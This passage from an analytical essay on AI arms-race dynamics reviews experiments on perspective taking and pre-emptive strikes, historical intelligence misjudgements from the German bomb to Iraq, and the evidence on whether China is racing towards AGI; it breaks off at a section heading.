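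Some of the laboratory evidence is encouraging. Canadian participants played a simulated arms race over several rounds and negotiated face to face. Pairs in which both players took the other's perspective earned more together and ended more peacefully. Pairs with more empathy, meaning they shared or cared about the other's feelings, had fewer peaceful endings. But the players could talk to each other, while the survey respondents had to imagine a distant government and may have imagined it wrongly.

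### Effort without accuracy

Few experiments on international relations have checked whether people who take another's perspective get it right. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 Americans on two issues that divide them, climate change and illegal immigration. Half the participants rated how much each of nine possible harms, from physical injury to loss of group status, worried them about one of the two issues. The other half gave the ratings they thought people worried about the issue would give.

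People who worry about an issue disagree about why, so Landau-Wells represented the answers of those who really were worried as a region in a mathematical space and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside. Participants who found the issue at least moderately dangerous guessed accurately 80% of the time on immigration and 86% on climate change. The others were accurate 60% and 59% of the time, no better than random answers. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the region than random ones, which suggests that they tried but had a mistaken idea of the people they were imagining.

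Neither party nor ideology explained the gap. A Democrat who feared illegal immigration could understand others who feared it. Asking participants to think first about the worried people's emotions, as some scholars advise, did not significantly improve their understanding.

Perspective taking faces a serious difficulty in a security dilemma because the two sides disagree about whether one side's weapons are a danger. An American official who thinks American AI is harmless is in the same position as a participant in Landau-Wells's study who does not fear climate change and has to explain why others do. The participants had an easier task because they were guessing about fellow Americans who were not their adversaries and had no reason to deceive them, and many different answers counted as right. The study covers only two issues in one country, but an adversary's fears should be harder to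 guess.

### Striking out of fear

Even an accurate view of a rival may not be enough. In *War or Peace?* (2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played the Preemptive Strike Game for money. Two players, who knew only each other's nationality, could each press a red button within 30 seconds. In the American version, each received $14 if neither pressed. Otherwise, the first to press received $12 and the other, who could not retaliate, received nothing.

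Pressing always loses a player money if the other would have done nothing, so greed is no reason to press, but fear that the other will press can be. Suppose the other player presses with probability s, and each has an even chance of being first if both press. Pressing is then worth 12 − 6s on average and waiting is worth 14 − 14s, so pressing is the better choice on average when s is above one quarter. Every national group expected a higher rate than that. Chinese players expected 34% of other Chinese players, 46% of Americans and 45% of Japanese to press. Japanese players expected 62% of the Chinese to press.

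Chinese players struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often, and American opponents 12 points more often, than they struck other Chinese players. Japanese players struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they struck other Japanese players. American students struck all nationalities at about the same rate and expected about half the players of each nationality to strike them.

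The researchers then offered those who had pressed the red button a blue one instead, which gave the same protection without ruining the other player and left both with 12 dollars. In each country, most of those who had struck switched to the blue button. Only 15% of all the Chinese students stayed with the red button against a Japanese opponent, and 24% of the Japanese students did so against a Chinese one. Most strikes were therefore defensive, though some players seemed willing to harm the other side.

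A player who understood the opponent's fear would still have reason to press the button, because a frightened opponent who presses takes the money just as a greedy one does. State B faced the same problem after it had correctly decided that A was probably only afraid. Understanding a rival's fear helps when there is some way to relieve it, and players in the red-button game had none. They also could not retaliate, so the game is more like a race in which the winner gains lasting control than a confrontation between two nuclear powers that can both strike back.

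A few minutes of television could shift expectations. In a second study, 127 American adults watched one of two CNN interviews, which presented economic ties with China as either good for both countries or a contest between them. Those who watched the contest interview struck Chinese opponents 13 points more often than Japanese ones, while those who watched the other treated the two about equally. The difference between the two audiences was only marginally significant. Anger at China's rise explained part of the contest interview's effect, but distrust of China did not.

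### Seeking the rival's view

Abbe concludes that perspective taking is useful but also needs "perspective seeking": looking for evidence of the other side's interests and motives, using it to test one's assumptions, and pausing to consider facts that do not fit. In the data-centre example, A's analysts only rework what they already believe when they imagine themselves in B's place, so the 0.2 does not change. If they find out how much computing B's banks and hospitals have ordered, they can replace the 0.2.

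Abbe's example is a 2020 call from General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, to the Chinese general Li Zuocheng. Milley later testified that Chinese leaders had come to believe an American attack was imminent, and that he called to reassure them. Americans knew they were planning no attack, so they could not have discovered that fear by reflecting on their own intentions. Milley had to know what the Chinese believed before he could correct it.

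Information from a rival, however, is useful only to the extent that the two sides trust each other. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington said the targeting had relied on outdated maps. China's leaders and public found this implausible, and the episode has damaged American credibility there ever since. A government that asks its rival what it wants may likewise be unable to trust the answer, because an aggressor and a frightened state would both say they want security. Asking works best on matters that a rival has less reason to hide, such as what it fears.

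### From survey respondents to officials

Most of these experiments used students and ordinary citizens, but a small number of officials decide whether a state will race. Officials have secret intelligence, specialist staff and years of experience, though some evidence suggests that these advantages make less difference than one might hope. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both elites and members of the public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Differences in their opinions came more from who the elites were than from what they knew.

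Working in groups does not remove the problem. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict, including assuming that harm was intentional. Groups were as biased as individuals. In a later experiment, reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. A cabinet may therefore hold on to a mistaken first impression longer than any of its members would alone.

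*The Damocles Delusion* analyzes American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, which officials did not write for voters. The more powerful these officials felt the United States was, the more threat they perceived from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. In an experiment in the same study, Americans also perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. If this holds for AI, a government that gains a lead might not feel safer.

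None of this shows that an official would give the same answer as a survey respondent. The Chinese respondents who favoured escalation in 2016 would not have had to fight the war that might follow, while Chinese leaders would have had to weigh that risk. Officials also have to predict what particular people think. Landau-Wells points out that a small group of advisers probably agree with each other more than a whole public does, so an outsider can give fewer answers that would be right. An outsider who knows the advisers' histories may be able to make up for that.

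## What past estimates of rival weapons programmes got wrong

Unlike the people in these experiments, intelligence agencies have to estimate real weapons programmes with their country's safety at stake. In a few cases, an occupying army, a defector or a satellite later revealed what the rival had been doing.

### The German atomic bomb

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Many of the physicists who saw that it might lead to a bomb had fled Nazi Europe, and they knew how able their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him. Einstein's evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute that was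 repeating American uranium experiments.

Einstein was right on both points, and Germany did have a uranium project. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to civilian researchers, whose small reactor experiments never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. That year the United States expanded its programme into the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

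General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held that until he had proof to the contrary, he must assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry. This was partly mirror imaging, since it assumed Germany had a programme like his own, but it was also a sensible precaution. If Hitler had got the bomb first, the result might have been fatal, whereas an unnecessary project seemed to waste only money.

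In November 1944 a scientific mission travelling with the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb, but the American bomb project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, when he learned that the Germans had given up. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki nine months after the Strasbourg discovery.

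The secrecy aimed at Germany also alerted the Soviet Union. Szilard had urged physicists to stop publishing on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from Western journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses this episode in a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history. The race against Germany, whose programme had shrunk to laboratory work, thus helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

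### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than it did. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects the declassified record, an internal history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Late that year, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it rushed. Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake, an Air Force forecast of about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. Analysts based that forecast partly on the floor space of a Moscow factory and partly on their belief that Moscow wanted to destroy a set of American targets that would take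 about that many bombers to hit.

CIA economists then studied the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed, but the belief about Soviet aims did not change, and after Sputnik the analysts applied the old figure to missiles.

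Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them. In February 1959 he said that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The testing record suggested a slower programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by August it could count only 15. The panel decided that Moscow was not rushing. The agencies agreed and lowered their forecast, but not by nearly enough:

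| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast, early 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

By April 1960, nobody had found a deployed Soviet intercontinental missile. That month a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated four others possible and rated none probable. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed many areas, which could explain the missing sites. But Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a programme of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and there was no sign of those either. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and raised its forecast for mid-1963 to 700 missiles.

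The dispute over launchers was also a dispute over Soviet intent. The head of Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States, while the other agencies thought it wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or strike pre-emptively. The Air Force had no better evidence than the other agencies, so its higher figures came from its more pessimistic view of Soviet aims. It also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy, which did not, gave the lowest forecasts. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started from different assumptions. Their ICBM estimates were more accurate, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

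Bird and Bird observe that the agencies had to prove a negative, which required photographs of every place where missiles might be. The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Moscow had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBMs, which needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fuelled for long. American analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missiles it was testing.

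The United States started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although the missile gap was actually in its own favour by 1961 and probably by 1959. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but mainly blames the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space flight. The agency had a reputation to protect, though Sputnik would probably have alarmed Congress even without the estimates.

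### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The West underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet government then enlarged its programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

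Western governments had some evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found the meat story believable. In 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But the West did not grasp the scale of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

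A plant that makes germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, so satellite images could do little to tell them apart. Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, made things worse. The United States had given up biological weapons partly because it thought they had little military value, and many Americans found it hard to believe that Moscow would spend heavily on them. Soviet officials made a similar error about the United States. Until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, believed that the Americans had secretly kept their programme.

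The United States and Britain did not restart their programmes. They accused Moscow in public, worked on defences and, after Pasechnik's defection, pressed Soviet leaders in private. Their restraint was real and would have been hard to fake, but it had not reassured officials in Moscow, who could not see it and did not believe in it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw inferences and understand ordinary language. Work began in 1982. American observers learned about the project from Japan's published plans and a conference to which it invited foreigners, not from secret intelligence. The plans frightened them because Japan had recently succeeded with cars, consumer electronics and memory chips. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the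 computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, and its leaders cited Japan's Fifth Generation computer project when they asked Congress for money. Over the next decade DARPA spent about $1 billion on chips, AI and military demonstrations, including a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

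The Japanese project was real, but it was smaller than the American one and far less successful than its critics feared. Its researchers built parallel computers that ran programs written in formal logic. Ordinary commercial machines soon caught up with them, and when the main project ended in 1992 nobody had a computer that could converse or reason as the planners had hoped. The ministry had set such high goals partly to inspire basic research and answer the complaint that Japan only copied other countries' inventions, but American observers treated the goals as forecasts. DARPA was no better at judging the difficulty of its own plans and also missed many of its AI goals.

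Japan did not respond with a larger programme, so no spiral followed. The American money also paid for useful work on parallel computing, which the United States might have wanted even without a Japanese threat.

### Iraq in 2002

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of these programmes. Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* records that they still put Iraq's probable chemical stockpile at a few hundred metric tons. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate's inquiry, reports that senators requested the estimate only in September 2002 and that the agencies had never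 before written a national estimate devoted to these programmes.

American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the search that followed found no active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had kept up the appearance of having such weapons to deter Iran and hold on to power at home, and he hoped to restart work once other countries lifted their sanctions.

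Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, argues that analysts believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction mainly because the belief was so plausible. Saddam had used poison gas against Iran and had obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, so doubtful reports looked convincing. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes through intermediaries, most US intelligence agencies concluded that it wanted them for enriching uranium. The tubes were for artillery rockets. Sanctions also barred Iraq from importing such tubes for conventional weapons, and it used front companies even for legitimate goods, so the secrecy fitted either purpose. Like State A with the data centres, analysts did not ask how likely Iraq would have been to buy the tubes secretly if it had no nuclear programme.

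Analysts also assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, and they knew that the Soviet Union, which had trained the Iraqis, had concealed its own biological weapons. Having missed two programmes, they were determined not to miss another. When searches found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq hid its weapons well.

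To illustrate the effect of that assumption with invented numbers, suppose analysts are 80% sure that a programme exists, and a search then finds nothing. If they think a search would miss a real programme 95% of the time, their confidence falls only to 79%. If they think it would miss one 30% of the time, their confidence falls to 55%. They therefore need an independent reason for the 95% figure, such as a series of recent deceptions they have uncovered. Jervis found that the agencies had none. Inlow had done better in 1960 by working out how many construction workers a large Soviet programme would need.

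The agencies also discounted or overlooked other evidence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. The public heard the opposite, and his testimony played little part in the later assessments, for reasons Jervis could not discover. An Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the American analysts who relied on him saw only summaries of German summaries. Jervis thinks the estimate would have been much less alarming without Curveball and without one CIA analyst who quickly decided that the tubes were for enrichment.

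Many people blame political pressure instead. Rovner (2012) argues that policymakers' pressure before the war led the agencies to turn worst-case scenarios into estimates. Jervis replies that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war also believed in the weapons, and that the American agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to al-Qaeda's September 2001 attacks. These comparisons suggest that pressure did not create the belief, but Jervis accepts that it encouraged excessive certainty. He also suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw that war was coming. Inspectors returned to Iraq in the last months before the invasion and found nothing, yet neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, still lists this as a puzzle.

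Jervis concludes that even good analysts would have been wrong about Iraq. He thinks the available evidence should have led them to say that Iraq probably had active programmes, but with much less confidence than the actual estimates expressed. He compares it to evidence strong enough to win a civil suit but too weak for a criminal conviction. The truth was very odd, and nobody, including opponents of the war, had proposed anything close to it. Iraqi scientists, for example, would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger.

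Jervis also doubts that a better estimate would have stopped the war, because President Bush had already moved towards it and no analyst could have promised that Saddam would never resume his programmes. But Jervis thinks a better estimate might have led many Democrats, members of Britain's Labour Party and Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, to refuse to support the war.

### Why famous failures are a poor guide to how often estimates fail

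In three of these cases, Germany, the missile gap and Iraq, a government overestimated its rival's programme. In the fourth, the West largely missed the Soviet biological programme. These cases can't show how often governments make each kind of error, because they are famous for estimates that failed and had large consequences. Finding the rate of failure would require counting all the estimates that agencies have made and all those that proved wrong, and Jervis thinks both numbers would be hard to establish.

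Famous failures are an unreliable guide to what causes failure. If Iraq had turned out to have the weapons, Jervis writes, few people would have noticed that analysts had been too certain or had trusted weak sources. Successful estimates may contain the same faults, but nobody sets up an inquiry into them. Relying on plausibility misled analysts about Iraq, but Jervis believes it gives the right answer most of the time. An agency that stopped relying on it might avoid another failure like Iraq but make many more ordinary mistakes.

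The list of known failures probably also undercounts missed programmes. A government that responds to a threat that does not exist often learns the truth once it has invaded the country or photographed all of it. A programme that nobody suspects may stay secret unless someone defects. Jervis mentions that Albania's chemical weapons programme also went undetected.

Comparing estimates within a single case is more informative. The US Army, Navy and Air Force saw the same evidence about Soviet missiles but made very different forecasts, which suggests that their assumptions and interests helped cause the differences. American analysts made serious errors about Iraq's weapons but were right that Saddam had no close working relationship with al-Qaeda.

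### What these cases have in common with AI

Hatz notes the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and companies do much of the work. But she argues that a comparison can be useful because of the differences. The five cases resemble AI programmes in different ways:

| Case | Similar to AI | Different from AI |
|---|---|---|
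| German bomb | Coming second seems disastrous, so governments prepare for the worst | Companies sell many AI systems, so rivals can test them |
| Missile gap | Leaders boast, and satellites can photograph the largest sites | Counting launchers settled the dispute, but counting data centres cannot show what they are for |
| Soviet biological weapons | Civilian and military work can use the same buildings and staff | Training the most advanced AI takes large amounts of electricity and many specialised chips, which are harder to hide |
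| Fifth Generation | Developers announce ambitious goals for a general-purpose technology | Far more money is at stake, and many AI products already work |
| Iraq | Secretive buying may have an ordinary explanation | The UN could inspect Iraq, and the United States could invade it |

A company barred by export controls from buying advanced chips openly has a reason to buy them through intermediaries, whether it wants them for an army or for a shopping website. An analyst who treats that secrecy as evidence of a military purpose is repeating the mistake analysts made about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

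By September 1961 American analysts could compare a forecast with photographs of actual launch sites, and most of the disagreement over the missile gap disappeared. Estimates of a rival's AI goals are harder to check this way. Photographs of data centres can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not whether its government wants AGI, and a rival cannot test a system that its developers have not released. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel, because the West learned its extent only when someone who had worked in it described it.

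## How American analysts read China's AI goals

Researchers who study China's AI goals from public sources work from plans, speeches, budgets and products, and their conclusions matter for American strategy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument common among people who worry about AI safety: the United States must slow down, but it cannot because China will not. Thompson adds that many people who defend American strategy this way first admit that they are not experts on China.

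American analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States, or mainly wants useful AI in its factories, offices and public services. A government in such a race would gather money, chips and scientists to win it. Much of the evidence would fit either view, as with State B's data centres. Chinese companies may also be racing while their government is not.

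### One phrase with two translations

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), literally "general artificial intelligence". It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many ordinary tasks but does most of them less well than people do.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan. Its research topics included mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation the Jamestown Foundation, traces a national pursuit of AGI back to this wording. Johnson also writes, inconsistently, that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the phrase. Qian accepts in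 a 2026 essay, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, that readers could safely take the 2017 wording to mean general-purpose AI. A government that only wanted more flexible software would have funded the same research, so the 2017 plan is weak evidence that China was pursuing AGI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the translation dispute is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the idea his colleague Ben Goertzel called AGI. In thousands of Chinese AI documents, their team found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

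That is good evidence about researchers, but officials have used the phrase more loosely. In December 2023, Anhui province co-hosted a national competition for innovative applications of 通用人工智能, which attracted more than 300 teams. Few people thought AGI existed in 2023, so the organisers almost certainly meant general-purpose AI. English usage can also be loose. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* uses "general purpose AI" in its subtitle and "artificial general intelligence" in its summary.

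By 2026 the meaning of 通用人工智能 had narrowed. In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation in the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily* about why the world is watching superintelligence, used the term beside the Chinese term for superintelligence, which makes most sense if 通用人工智能 means AGI. The next month China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "artificial general intelligence" in the introduction.

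In March 2026 the Chinese government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which encourages researchers to explore paths towards 通用人工智能. The next sentence promotes 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). Qian infers that the government now treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate. The verb "explore" supports this reading, because general-purpose AI was already in daily use and nobody needed to explore paths to it.

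Even so, specialists disagree about what the national documents contain. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, nine years after the text that Johnson relies on. An article in China-US Focus denies that China's strategic documents explicitly use the concept. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the passage on AGI takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document.

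The phrase in the 2026 plan probably does mean AGI. But a government focused on spreading AI would also write half a sentence about exploring AGI if it wanted to keep its options open. Finding the phrase in many documents adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China is racing to AGI at 30%, and thinks each use of the phrase is one and a half times as likely to come from a racing government as from a spreading one. Five independent uses would raise the estimate to 76%. If all five depend on the same translation, they are worth little more than one, which would raise it to 39%.

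### The AI+ plan

In August 2025 China's State Council issued the AI+ plan to put AI into science, industry, consumption and government. It sets targets of 70% adoption of new AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson in September 2026 that the plan was China's biggest AI policy in recent years, and that President Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. That month VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly described Chinese officials to American readers as preoccupied with control and adoption.

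The plan's targets measure how widely AI is used, and a country could meet them with modest models. A China that mainly wanted to spread AI through its economy would choose such targets. A China racing to build the most advanced AI might choose them too, since widespread use brings in money and data, and a government has little reason to announce a race. Suppose China would publish such a plan with probability 0.95 if it were focused on spreading AI and 0.8 if it were racing. An analyst who initially saw a 30% chance that China was racing would lower that estimate only to 27% after reading the plan.

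Johnson reads the plan the other way, as proof that AGI has become part of long-term national planning. Johnson's evidence is that the State Council ordered faster work on large AI models for science and tied the spread of AI to goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. None of the phrases Johnson quotes from the plan contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. Johnson also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told its officials to develop general and industry-specific large models together. The ministry's phrase was 通用大模型, the general-purpose models that the Five-Year Plan later listed separately from AGI.

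### Money, chips and open models

Spending is stronger evidence of China's AI goals than wording. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 dialogue between someone who believes China is in an AI race and a sceptic, the sceptic points out that China had spent only about $300 million on its state AI "megaproject". The money went to dozens of small research projects, and none of it built a giant computing cluster. This was evidence against a state race in early 2025, though the figure excludes company spending and any secret budget.

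China's shortage of computing power is weaker evidence of its aims. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. By the middle of the year, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories had learned to manage the shortage, partly by using engineers' time to adapt models to Chinese chips. American export controls cause much of the shortage, so it would look much the same whether China was racing but unable to buy chips or did not want them.

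How China uses its limited chips is more informative. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, whereas a government in a hurry would presumably pool its chips in one or two laboratories. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have pushed these developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

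Chinese companies also give away much of what they build. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a September essay on AI's development and governance, notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all published the full weights of their leading models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. This openness is the reverse of what alerted Georgy Flyorov to a secret bomb project in 1942, when he noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. It is some of the better evidence against a secret race, because a government that expected its best model to decide the contest with the United States would be unlikely to let companies share it with American engineers.

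China's interest in spreading its AI abroad is weak evidence against rivalry, because a government can want to do this to win influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Qiushi's *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), a November commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, presents open models as China's answer to countries that try to monopolise chips and data.

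Analysts can also mistake good models for evidence of a national goal. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3% in October. The Wire China reports that strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu shocked people who had inferred from Beijing's interest in deployment that Chinese laboratories were not aiming for the frontier. Those people had misjudged the companies. A small gap shows what the companies can build, but not whether the government asked for it.

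### What laboratory leaders say and build

Chinese company leaders talk about AGI far more plainly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In the February 2026 essay *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan contrasts these leaders with Chinese policymakers, who do not seem focused on a race. Chan notes that the report of Xi's April 2025 meeting on AI with the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, did not mention AGI.

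Talk of AGI or superintelligence is easy for Chinese companies and can attract investors. In *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), Sheehan told NBC News that Alibaba had set a grandiose goal but was really selling cloud services. A leaked transcript from May 2026 is somewhat better evidence of a company's goals because the meeting was closed to the public, though the audience was still investors. Thompson reports that it shows Liang committed to building AGI.

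During 2026, discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson in September that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can let the Americans solve the hard safety problems and then use their solutions.

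American laboratories expect AI to write the code for better AI, in a loop that could run very quickly. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists describe a different route to AGI, with a loop that includes acting in the physical world. A system learns from images and sound as well as text, and builds a world model, an internal simulation that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot body then acts, and the results become training data for the next round. This loop would run slowly, but it would suit a country with many robot factories and few advanced chips. Qian thinks the American theory suits American strengths in the same way.

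Laboratories can also build such loops without naming them. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed its own records of using tools back into its training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation used the term recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searches for it will miss this work. Even an analyst who finds the work will learn little about the organisations' aims, because automated coding is useful to any software company.

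Some of the pressure to race comes from other companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year. Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He also distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI, and wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. His reasons are close to a restrainer's, but the rivals he describes are companies, and his post is not evidence about orders from Beijing.

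### An army newspaper on AGI

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu had been a major general and had designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. The article uses the Chinese term 通用人工智能 once and the English abbreviation AGI after that, so it clearly means artificial general intelligence.

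Rong and Hu thought AGI would change war far more than cyber weapons had. They argued that it would favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence and creating new security dilemmas. Better intelligence might reduce miscalculation but also make leaders overconfident. They doubted that people could control a much more capable system and insisted that humans must keep the final say. They ended with the need to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI.

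The article shows that some Chinese military thinkers took AGI seriously by early 2025. It is almost no help in judging whether China is racing or frightened, because an officer would warn of a surprise attack in either case. It is also a newspaper article with no budget or programme attached, and over the next year military writing turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment. Western policy analysts paid the article little attention for more than a year, which is a reason to doubt how much of China's military debate they see.

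### The Qiushi essay

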